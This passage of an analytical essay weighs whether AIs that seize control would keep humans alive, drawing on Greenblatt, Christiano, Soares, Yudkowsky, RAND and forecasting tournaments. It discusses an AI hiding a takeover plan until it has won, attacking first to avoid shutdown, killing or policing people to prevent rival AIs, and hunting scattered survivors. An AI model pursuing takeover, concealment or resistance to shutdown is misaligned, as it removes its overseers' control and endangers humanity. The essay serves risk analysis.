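All of these effects except the diversion of food supplies depend on growth, which some AIs might not want. Greenblatt considers AIs that don't care about expanding, or that dislike change for its own sake, but argues that one fast-growing AI among several would be enough to cause these effects unless the others stopped it. Binder similarly argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would open in a neighboring state, and that if the United States and China both stopped, they would still have to prevent every other country from going ahead.

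This reasoning is strongest when no AI can stop the others from growing. A single AI that had taken over the world could limit growth as much as it liked, and so could a group of AIs able to enforce an agreement. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one reader objected that Soares seemed to assume a single AI in charge. Another replied that the number of AIs made little difference, because several could agree to divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Such a deal would end their race to grow, but it would help people only if it also limited the damage to Earth.

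Unless AIs agree to limit their growth, they might expand faster than any of them would have chosen to. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days sooner gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but it could win one of them a much larger share of resources. An AI that didn't especially want to grow could still strip the land and burn the coal for fear of losing to its rivals.

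Greenblatt doubts that an AI's reluctance to expand would make a huge difference to people's chances, since its other activities might kill them anyway. That may be too pessimistic if growth is slow. At 1 per cent a year, energy use would take about 680 years to reach the level that warms Earth by 10 °C, well past the 300-year limit in Greenblatt's definition of extinction. But at about 2.3 per cent a year, only a little faster than human energy use has grown over the past half-century, it would reach that level within 300 years.

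## What it would cost an AI to keep humans alive

An AI whose industry was about to make Earth uninhabitable could keep people alive in at least three ways. It could preserve Earth by limiting what it built here and expanding in space instead. It could let Earth become uninhabitable and move people into shelters with their own air, water and food. Or it could scan people's brains and keep them as uploads.

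In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that preserving Earth would use the most resources of these options, though probably less than a billionth of what AIs could eventually reach. Uploads would use the least, perhaps a trillionth. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would very likely slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Christiano, replying to Soares, guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone, and expected the delay from sparing people to be closer to a month than to a year.

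Neither writer shows how he converted the length of a delay into a share of resources, but a reader can check the conversion with some cosmology.

### The price of a delay

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. Each year some galaxies therefore pass out of reach for good, even for a probe travelling at almost the speed of light. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how fast this happens. On a scale that leaves out the expansion itself, everything we could still affect lies within 16.5 billion light years, and that distance shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies out of some 20 billion. For a delay of t years, up to many thousands of years:

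share of resources lost ≈ t / 5 billion

The table applies this to several delays. A patient AI values a resource the same no matter when it gets it. The last column is for an AI that values anything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait.

| Delay | Loss for a patient AI | Loss for an AI that discounts at 1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | about 1 part in a trillion | 0.005 per cent |
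| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion | 0.08 per cent |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 per cent |
| 5 years | 1 part in a billion | 5 per cent |
| 30 years | 1 part in 170 million | 26 per cent |

Greenblatt's figures hold up well for a patient AI. If preserving Earth delayed its expansion by almost five years, it would still lose less than a billionth of the resources it could otherwise reach. His figure of a trillionth for uploads corresponds to a delay of about two days. Scanning eight billion people could take much longer than that without delaying the AI's overall expansion by more than two days, because the rest of its industry could keep growing in the meantime. Even a 30-year delay to the whole expansion, about as long as Armstrong and Sandberg allow for dismantling Mercury, would lose the AI very little.

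An AI that had already spread to other stars would give up very little by leaving Earth to humans. Ord estimates that between 10^21 and 10^23 stars are within reach, and thousands of them become unreachable every second. A patient AI would therefore lose less by giving humans the Sun and all its planets forever than by delaying its expansion by a thousandth of a second. At the beginning, however, the AI has only the Solar System, and leaving part of it unused would slow its growth.

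Ord also points out that a civilisation should be glad to wait a year if this improved its spacecraft's speed, or its chance of success, by one part in 5 billion. A patient AI might therefore pause anyway, for example to test its probes more thoroughly, and sparing people might then not delay it further.

These calculations assume the standard model of cosmology. If the universe's expansion is not accelerating, a delay might not put any galaxies out of reach. Slower probes would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that the share lost to delay stays much the same at any speed above about 2 per cent of the speed of light. Stars also burn their fuel while the AI waits. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years, so a year of its light is about one ten-billionth of the total. Including this lost light could raise the estimated loss from a year's delay by about half.

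### Shelters

Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a human body runs on about 100 watts. For eight billion people, that comes to 0.8 terawatts, but they need it as food. If crops grown under lamps returned 1 per cent of the electricity as food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, about four times present human energy use.

Suppose the AI's industry uses N times as much energy as humans use now, and it sets aside four of those N units for shelters. The remaining industry is then behind schedule by:

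delay = doubling time × log₂[N / (N − 4)]

If output doubles every year, the AI falls behind by about 11 weeks when N is 30 and about three weeks when N is 100. These figures include only the power for growing food. The AI would also have to build the shelters and move people into them, but the result is at least close to Greenblatt's estimate of under a month.

The longer the AI waited, the less of its resources the shelters would take, but more people would die before they opened. By the time N reached 30, an AI that relied on solar panels might already have taken most of the cropland. The AI could also shelter fewer people. Sheltering a million would take about an eight-thousandth as much power as sheltering everyone and would prevent extinction, but almost everyone else would die. Greenblatt warns that an AI with only a very small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans,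 with the survivors confined to a shelter.

The AI would also have to make sure that the survivors couldn't threaten it. Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could do this with much less than a trillionth of its resources, leaving much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would seriously inconvenience it.

### Sunlight for Earth

Preserving Earth would also mean letting sunlight through any Dyson swarm. Earth has a radius r of about 6,370 kilometres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. Seen from the Sun, it covers this share of the sky:

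πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That figure applies if the gap in the swarm follows Earth around its orbit, with collectors moving or turning aside as Earth passes. If the collectors can't do this, the builders have to leave a permanent gap along the whole orbit. The permanent gap is a band of height 2r and length 2πd, so its share of the sky is r/d, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. It loses nearly 100,000 times as much sunlight as the moving gap.

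Both figures are based on treating the Sun as a point. It is half a degree wide in Earth's sky, so some of the sunlight that reaches us comes from its edges and would cross a swarm at Mercury's distance well away from the line between the centres of the Sun and Earth. To give Earth its full daylight, such a swarm would need a moving gap of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of its area, or a permanent one of about 0.7 per cent. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. The AI could also close the gap and send Earth its light with mirrors, which would bring the share of the Sun's output it gives up back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

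Losing 0.7 per cent of the Sun's output for ever might matter to an AI that wanted only the Solar System, but it would barely delay one that wanted distant galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's finished swarm takes six hours to collect the energy for its probes, and the largest of these gaps would add less than three minutes.

### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't spare us just because doing so would take very little of its energy. He is answering people who say that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. He takes the smallest of the sunlight figures, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and applies it to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and that fraction of it is about $77. He won't send you $77 just because he would barely miss it. Similarly, an AI that leaves a gap in its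 swarm for Earth's sunlight has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, and letting that light through matters to it only if it wants something on Earth to survive.

Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, you would be unlikely to benefit, because he would run out after fewer than three billion purchases and there are many more things than that to buy. He could certainly afford a $77 cookie, but whether he would buy one depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to.

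Some readers thought Yudkowsky had picked a bad example. One pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a guess that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's essay says the comparison isn't about whether Arnault has ever done any good, and that narrower point is reasonable. Another reader objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already had, and people usually grant that more readily than they give a gift. This is a fair point about people, but an indifferent AI would not make that distinction.

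A third reader imagined an advanced AI refusing to spare Earth for humans because every earlier AI model would then want an Earth too. The worry is that many small requests might add up to a large demand on resources. But humans and other living things are already here, and one delay could save them all, whereas each earlier model in the story wants its own planet.

A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year for all of humanity together. In his reply to Soares, Christiano argues that most human societies would pay far more than that for all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment. Because the price is so low, he thinks almost any preference an AI had about humans, for or against, would decide whether it kept them alive.

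Yudkowsky and Christiano can both be right. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people, and v the share it would be willing to give up. The AI spares them if v is greater than c. Yudkowsky is talking about an AI for which v is zero, which wouldn't spare people if doing so took any resources at all. Christiano is talking about an AI for which v is slightly above zero, so it matters a great deal whether c is a tenth or a ten-billionth. If c is tiny, a very weak motive to spare people could be enough, though the AI would still need to have one. Yudkowsky partly accepts this when he says that if developers could make an AI care about humanity, the size of the Solar System wouldn't matter.

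### How much caring is enough

Even a ten-billionth of the reachable universe is two galaxies. Whether an AI would give those up to keep us alive depends on how its concern for humans grows as it gains resources.

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that counts killing one person as a loss of 1 unit of value and can get 1,000 units from a star. Killing all eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, and the commenter concludes that the AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing us. But if Ord's lower star count is right, the AI would lose that many stars in just 20 minutes or so of delay. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at about two stars, or about 200 at the higher count.

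So an AI could care about people a good deal, by ordinary standards, and still decide that keeping us alive would take too many resources. By slight caring, Greenblatt means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however rich it turns out to be. Someone who gives a fixed percentage of their income to charity behaves like this, because the gift grows with the income. An AI that simply added up the value of everything it could make from the matter in the universe would not behave this way. Christiano's claim that almost any preference would settle the question therefore seems too strong. It holds for concern that scales with wealth, but a fixed amount of concern could be outweighed by what the AI could gain from a galaxy.

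### Impatience

Greenblatt's main exception is an AI that is in a hurry. If it discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, waiting a month means giving up about 0.08 per cent of everything it expects to get. That is about 50 million times what a patient AI would give up, so a very slight preference for human survival would no longer be enough to make it wait.

An AI could count as impatient in this sense while seeming very patient to us. Greenblatt worries about an AI for which a month's delay reduces the value of what it wants by much more than a millionth. A discount rate of about 0.0012 per cent a year is enough to reduce it by a millionth a month, and at that rate something would lose half its value only after a 58,000-year wait. The AI also doesn't need to dislike waiting itself. Greenblatt thinks several kinds of preference could produce the same behaviour, and a race with other AIs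 could too.

An impatient AI would care mostly about what it could build near the Sun in the next few centuries. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, resources that arrive in 1,000 years are worth less than a twenty-thousandth of the same resources today, so other galaxies would be worth practically nothing to it. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so giving it up would be a large sacrifice for this AI even if it caused no delay. Keeping humans alive in shelters or as uploads would require it to give up much less.

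Greenblatt argues that most impatient AIs would have less reason to take over the world, since much of what they wanted might have lost its value by the time they succeeded, and that they would be more willing to accept deals from humans. This seems right for very impatient AIs. But an AI that discounted the future at 1 per cent a year and spent ten years on a takeover would lose less than 10 per cent of the value of what it won. It would still have nearly as much reason to try, and it would then lose a lot by sparing us.

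### Tiny priorities that nobody gets round to

An AI could also want to spare people, have the resources to do it, and still not do it. Most drivers would give up a second of their journey to avoid running over a frog, but few get out on a wet night to check the road, because that takes more effort than they are willing to make for a frog. Greenblatt thinks people and organisations basically never do a good job of something that takes extremely few resources, matters extremely little to them, and is unrelated to whatever else they are doing.

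An AI might have the same trouble. Keeping people alive is a fairly specific project that somebody has to plan, supervise and fit around everything else. This overhead could be a bigger loss to the AI than the delay itself, and the figures above don't include it. Very capable AIs should make fewer obvious mistakes than people do, but ignoring a trillionth of their interests may not be much of a mistake.

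On the other hand, an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion would be planning in great detail anyway, and it could assign the job to one of its many copies. The death of everyone on Earth would also be much harder to overlook than the death of a frog. Greenblatt concludes that it is plausible but unlikely that AIs would be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, understand this about themselves, and still never do it. I would not raise the odds of human extinction on this account for an AI that plans everything in advance, but an AI that doesn't could act too late. It could put off most small tasks until it is richer and they are easier, but it would have to shelter or scan people before heat or hunger killed them.

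## Deliberate killing, conflict and the chances of scattered survivors

If people are harmless, an AI gives up little by sparing them. But if they could stop it from taking power, or take power back later, keeping them alive puts everything it hopes to gain at risk. Even a small chance of losing all that can matter far more to the AI than a month's delay.

Suppose killing people would raise an AI's chance of ending up in control by d. An indifferent AI would kill them for any d above zero. An AI that cared slightly about people, enough to give up a share v of its resources to spare them, would still kill them if d were greater than about v. If v is a billionth and killing people improves the AI's chances by one percentage point, d is ten million times v. This supports Greenblatt's view that slight caring could protect people from the side effects of industry but would do little for them in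 a struggle for power.

### Winning and keeping power

An AI that is barely strong enough to take over has the most to gain from killing. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that such an AI might threaten humans to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. It might also have no other way to be sure people are harmless. Greenblatt similarly argues in his notes for Redwood Research that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would struggle to make success very likely without doing so. Even after a takeover, AIs without complete control might exterminate most people to make their position safer. He thinks the struggle could kill most of humanity or almost nobody, and guesses that it would kill about a quarter of people on average if industry had not already caused extinction.

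For a very powerful AI, d is close to zero. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut the danger from humans to less than one in a billion. If he is right, killing them would then reduce the AI's risk by no more than that.

Mass killing can also make a takeover harder. The Existential Risk Observatory points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that those who seize power by force seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. But people surrender because they expect to live. If they knew that an AI would kill them all, they would have no reason to stop fighting. An AI that planned to kill everyone would therefore do better to hide its plan until it had won.

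### Attempts that fail

An AI could kill many people even if its attempt to take over failed. Greenblatt includes deaths from failed attempts in his estimate, and thinks mass death becomes more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because at least one might benefit from something like a pandemic. If ten AIs each made an independent attempt with a 5 per cent chance of causing mass death, the chance that at least one would cause it is about 40 per cent.

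An AI that depends on human workers has a reason not to kill everyone, but only if it expects to survive. An AI that expects its developers to delete it next week loses very little if the power grid fails next month for lack of workers.

Present AI systems probably can't make a serious attempt at a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But AI systems may not acquire these abilities at the same rate. An AI that could plan a takeover but couldn't yet hide the plan might do great damage before people stopped it. Greenblatt notes that safety measures could prevent deaths from such attempts even if they did not prevent an eventual takeover.

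### Stopping humans from building a rival

Soares argues that an AI could have a motive for killing people even after defeating them, because humans who had built one superintelligence might build another. Humans might be unable to challenge the first AI by themselves, but a second one could. Soares thinks killing everyone would be much easier than building a monitoring system that catches every such project while clever people try to evade it.

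One reply under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that the AI could instead police humans by assigning each person several superintelligent police, which could also run people's homes and life support. The commenter argues that this would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

That looks too optimistic for the first few years, but not by enough to change the conclusion. At the efficiency assumed earlier for crops grown under lamps, feeding one person takes about 10 kilowatts, roughly what a present-day server with eight AI chips draws. One server for each of eight billion people would double the power the shelters need. If the AI's industry used 100 times as much energy as humans do now and doubled every year, the servers would delay its growth by about three more weeks. A patient AI would lose about one part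 in 80 billion of the resources it could reach.

Nobody knows how much hardware a superintelligent AI would need to police people, but it wouldn't have to watch everyone equally closely. With current methods, building a rival AI takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and an AI that controlled the chip factories and the grid could withhold both. If a superintelligence could one day run on a laptop, the AI would also have to take away people's computers.

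Timing is also a problem for Soares's comparison. He suggests in a footnote that the AI would get rid of humans early, before they could create other AIs. But at that stage it might still need human workers, and it would have to prevent them from building a rival in the meantime. By the time it no longer needed them, it would already have a working system for monitoring them, so killing them would save only the resources needed to run that system. This objection doesn't apply to an AI that is self-sufficient from the start.

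To kill everyone, the AI would also have to find everyone, which takes much of the same surveillance. If it only wanted to prevent a rival AI, it could skip most of the search, because a village without electricity can't build a superintelligence. That motive might lead it to kill engineers, or everyone in an industrial society, but would give it little reason to search the Amazon for isolated groups.

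An indifferent AI would kill people rather than police them if killing used even slightly fewer resources. But policing would use so few resources that an AI that cared slightly about people, and had already secured its power, could easily prefer it.

### Races and wars between AIs

Humans might pose little danger to an AI that could police them easily, but another AI could still be dangerous. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human death after a takeover, because a single AI could gain so much by expanding a few days before its rivals.

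Two AIs that would otherwise split the reachable universe equally would together lose about one part in 600 billion of it, by Ord's figures, if both waited three days. If only one waited, the other's probes would leave three days earlier and, at the same speed, reach every galaxy first. The AI that waited would then lose its entire half, provided that whoever arrives first can keep what it finds. A delay that would be trivial for a single AI in charge could therefore be ruinous in a race, even for an AI that would prefer to spare people.

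A few days' lead would usually matter less on Earth. If industry doubles every year, an AI that is three days ahead has about 0.6 per cent more of everything than its rival. If it doubles every month, the lead is about 7 per cent. A lead of either size could decide a war between evenly matched sides, but it wouldn't help a much weaker side very much.

Soares doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If it is easy, one AI wins quickly and then has no rival forcing it to rush. People would then be safer from war, but an indifferent winner would still kill them as its industry grew.

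Even an AI in a race could save some people. At 100 times present energy use, with output doubling every year, diverting enough power to grow food for a million people in shelters would delay the AI by only about four minutes. Building and defending the shelters would take longer, and the other side might attack them. Still, it is much easier to see how a race could kill billions than how it could lead an AI that cared slightly about humans to let them all die. Greenblatt worries about industrial races only if the AIs can't coordinate and keeping humans alive would take a substantial fraction of the resources of any AI that tried.

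### What forecasters expected

Even if an AI had a reason to kill everyone, many people doubt that it could. This was one of the main arguments in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast various dangers to humanity, debated them in teams and revised their forecasts. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term questions in politics and economics.

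Rose Hadshar summarises the results on AI in a post written with the institute. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe, which shows roughly how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to leave almost nobody alive.

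| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13 per cent | 0.38 per cent | about 1 in 6 |
| AI, domain experts | 12 per cent | 3 per cent | 1 in 4 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4 per cent | 0.074 per cent | about 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 1 in 80 |

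The last column is only a rough guide, because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other and the pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament. But the differences are large. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one, yet their medians imply that an AI catastrophe would be about ten times as likely to end in extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might miss an uncontacted tribe, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down the survivors.

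Forecasters who thought AI extinction unlikely stressed how hard it would be to organise. They argued that humans would defend themselves, and that AI might improve human security as well as weaken it. They also pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, where an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes. The tribes alone would be twice the tournament's extinction threshold. Another team argued that such people would pose little or no threat to an AI, so it would have no more reason to exterminate them than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

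Those who gave higher estimates replied that an AI could develop weapons nobody has thought of yet, and that it might need to succeed only once. It could also have a reason to attack first, to stop people from shutting it down. Like Christiano, some thought AIs might fight each other for resources and kill humans in the process.

The raccoon comparison is a good argument if the AI would kill people only because they threaten it. It is much weaker if the AI wants their land, since a solar-powered AI would probably build first in deserts such as the Sahara.

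These percentages account for the chance that nobody builds a sufficiently powerful AI by 2100, or that the AI does what its developers want, so they don't measure the chance of dying after a takeover. In a later survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, while domain experts put it at 6 and 7 per cent. These figures still allow for the possibility that AIs never take over.

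It is also hard to say how much weight the forecasts deserve. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence about how well superforecasters predict technical subjects or distant events. All the forecasts predate ChatGPT's release, and some participants later complained that teammates had answered carelessly. The experts may not have been typical either, since 42 per cent had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

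In a follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. Neither side moved much towards the other on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They came closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent. If an AI took several centuries to eliminate the last survivors, that would count in the thousand-year forecast but not in one that stopped at 2100.

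### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

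The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in total, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

The team found extinction by disease harder to dismiss, and couldn't rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought an AI might come closer to killing everyone. Its main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

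The RAND researchers concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but that a determined actor could heat the whole planet until it was uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause this.

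In Vermeer's summary, it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill us all. That is a reasonable reading, but the hypothesis held only for nuclear war. The disease scenario left it undecided, and the heating scenario may have refuted it.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need all four of the following to succeed:

1. An objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
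3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without human support, so that it can finish off the survivors after society collapses.

RAND's list describes an AI operating in a world that humans still run. After a takeover, the AI would already control the weapons and factories, and it would no longer have to hide anything or persuade anyone. It would still have to become self-sufficient, which could take years or decades. It would then meet every condition on the list except having the objective of causing human extinction.

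AIs may not need to aim at human extinction to cause it. The RAND team found that none of the scenarios it studied could happen by accident, which is believable for those three. But it did not study an automated economy that keeps doubling in size, whose waste heat could make Earth uninhabitable whether or not the AIs had that aim.

The Existential Risk Observatory's main criticism, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, is that an AI needs only to gain control first, which takes far less killing, and can then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A reader objected that losing control would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier, and that the critics should describe a strategy that works. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest, as many genocides have shown.

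The Dutch example illustrates this better than the Observatory's article does. After the surrender, the German occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which they could not have done while the Dutch army was holding them off. It is still fair to ask for a strategy, because controlling a population doesn't help an AI find people who were never under anyone's control.

### Survivors with an opponent

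Scattered survivors have a good chance of recovering if the disaster ends. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, the population would reach eight billion again after about 1,400 years.

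An AI that kept looking for them would change this. If the survivors' numbers grow at a rate g per year and the AI kills them at a rate h, then after t years:

survivors = starting number × exp((g − h) × t)

They recover if g is greater than h and die out if g is smaller. If the AI killed the 800,000 survivors of RAND's hypothetical disease only 5 per cent a year faster than they could replace their losses, fewer than 5,000 would remain after about a century, and none after roughly 270 years. So the AI wouldn't need a perfect plan for killing everyone at once, and could still succeed if it missed most of the survivors every year.

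The formula is too simple because it ignores important changes in h and g. The AI would find careless groups first, so h would fall as only the best-hidden people remained. But hiding would also reduce g, because people who couldn't light fires, clear fields or trade with their neighbours would have trouble feeding children.

RAND's report also acknowledges that survivors could be in danger even if the AI didn't hunt them down. According to The Sociable, it says that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to reach everybody.

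An AI might not bother to hunt people who posed no threat to it. If it also built mostly in space and left Earth habitable, small groups could survive for a long time in forests, in mountains and on islands. The intuition that humans are hard to kill is most plausible in this scenario. But an indifferent AI would leave Earth alone only as long as it had no better use for the planet.

If the AI expanded on Earth instead, living somewhere remote would only delay people's deaths. A group hidden in a forest would be safe until the AI cleared it, and the people who had moved to the poles until the poles became too hot. People in a well-stocked bunker could outlast a nuclear winter, because the sky would clear after some years, but if the AI's industry kept growing, conditions outside would only get worse.

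## Trade, property and the value of human work to an AI

An AI might also leave people alive because it gained more from cooperating with them than from killing them. It has an obvious reason to do so while it needs human workers to run its supply chain. Some economists and lawyers argue that it could still have such a reason long after machines had become better than people at every job.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

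The argument uses comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 chips or 100 loaves of bread, while a person can make either 1 chip or 2 loaves. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one chip for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only half a chip. Both therefore benefit if the AI gives the person between half a chip and one chip for each loaf.

Say they agree to trade each loaf for three-quarters of a chip. The person bakes two loaves in an hour and trades them for 1.5 chips, rather than using the hour to make one chip. The AI gives up 1.5 chips for the two loaves, whereas baking them itself would have meant making two fewer chips. Each ends up half a chip better off.

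Steve Newman points out in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. In this example, half a chip is 18 seconds of work for the AI, so it would lose by trading if it spent longer than that each hour giving instructions and checking the bread. Newman adds that people would also make worse use of expensive materials. If AIs drive more safely, nobody will want a person driving a delivery van.

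A more capable AI might gain more from trade. If it became ten times better at making chips but no better at baking, each loaf it baked would mean making ten fewer chips, so it would trade up to 20 chips for an hour of human baking. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. However clever it became, any computing power it used to steer repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. It might therefore offer people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for looking after its servers.

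Salib and Goldstein conclude that the gains from trade generally grow as an AI becomes more powerful, but this depends on the AI improving more at some tasks than at others. If it became ten times better at baking too, it would again give up one chip for each loaf it baked, so an hour of human baking would save it at most one chip. It could now make that chip in less than four seconds, down from 36.

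### What it takes to keep a person

The example leaves out the land and energy needed to keep the baker alive. Suppose those resources could instead run a machine that bakes 100 loaves an hour, while the baker bakes two. Even if the baker gave the AI every loaf for free, the AI would get 98 more loaves an hour from the machine, so no wage would be low enough to make keeping the baker worthwhile.

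A self-interested AI gains from keeping someone alive only if their work is worth more to it than the best other use of the land, energy and materials they consume. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. If solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre covered that land, they would supply about 75 kilowatts, enough to run seven of today's eight-chip AI servers. The work of someone who lived off that land would therefore have to be worth more to the AI than the work of about 56 chips running day and night, or about eight chips if the person lived in a shelter and ate food grown under lamps. Future chips will probably do more work per watt, but people will need about as much food as they do now.

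Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But they argue that this incentive depends on which resource is scarce. People need energy to live, but not AI chips. If electricity were plentiful and chips were scarce, the AI would have nothing to run on the extra power. It could pay people in food for other work and save its chips for work that only chips could do well.

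This might describe the first years after a takeover, but it is less likely to last. An industry that is short of chips keeps building chip factories until another chip is worth no more than the energy, materials and land needed to make and run it. A growing AI economy would therefore end up competing with people for resources they need to live. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But waste heat could then limit growth on Earth.

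Comparative advantage also has a hidden assumption that neither side can seize what the other has. The theorem shows that trading is at least as good as leaving each other alone, but it doesn't compare trading with robbery. After a takeover, AIs could take people's land and power stations whenever they liked. Trade would protect people only if they were worth more to the AIs alive and cooperative than the things they used, or if something else made robbery a bad idea.

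### Ants and horses

People often say that an AI won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. In a post for AI Impacts, Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and thinks it could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks inside walls and carry glue into cracks. Even a simple deal, in which the ants left a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. But ants don't understand us, and an ant may also be unable to keep a promise it made five minutes ago.

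An AI could talk to us, so the communication barrier that stops us from trading with ants wouldn't apply. But Grace acknowledges that humans may eventually have less to offer an AI than ants have to offer us, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AIs will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while before then.

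Soares replies that an AI wouldn't have to trade with us as we are, because it could take us apart and rearrange us into a better partner. People can't do this with ants because nobody knows how to build a robot that small that repairs itself and runs on crumbs. If cafeterias could buy such robots, they would probably do so and keep poisoning the ants. So Grace is right that weakness alone doesn't make a creature useless, but being useful protects it only until someone can make a better replacement from the same resources.

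This happened to working horses. The US Census of Agriculture counted about 20 million horses and more than five million mules on farms in 1920, but only about three million of the two together in 1959, a fall of nearly 90 per cent. Horses were as strong as before, and they still had a comparative advantage in something. But growing their feed had taken roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, according to the Department of Agriculture, and tractors needed no feed. Farmers bred fewer replacements and sold many of the animals for slaughter.

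The number of horses on farms recovered to about four million in 2007, then fell to about 2.4 million in 2022. Many more live elsewhere, and the American Horse Council, an industry group, puts the current total at between six and seven million. People keep most of them for riding, racing or company. Unlike people, horses never owned the land that fed them, and they couldn't bargain with anyone who wanted it.

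### What trade did for colonised peoples

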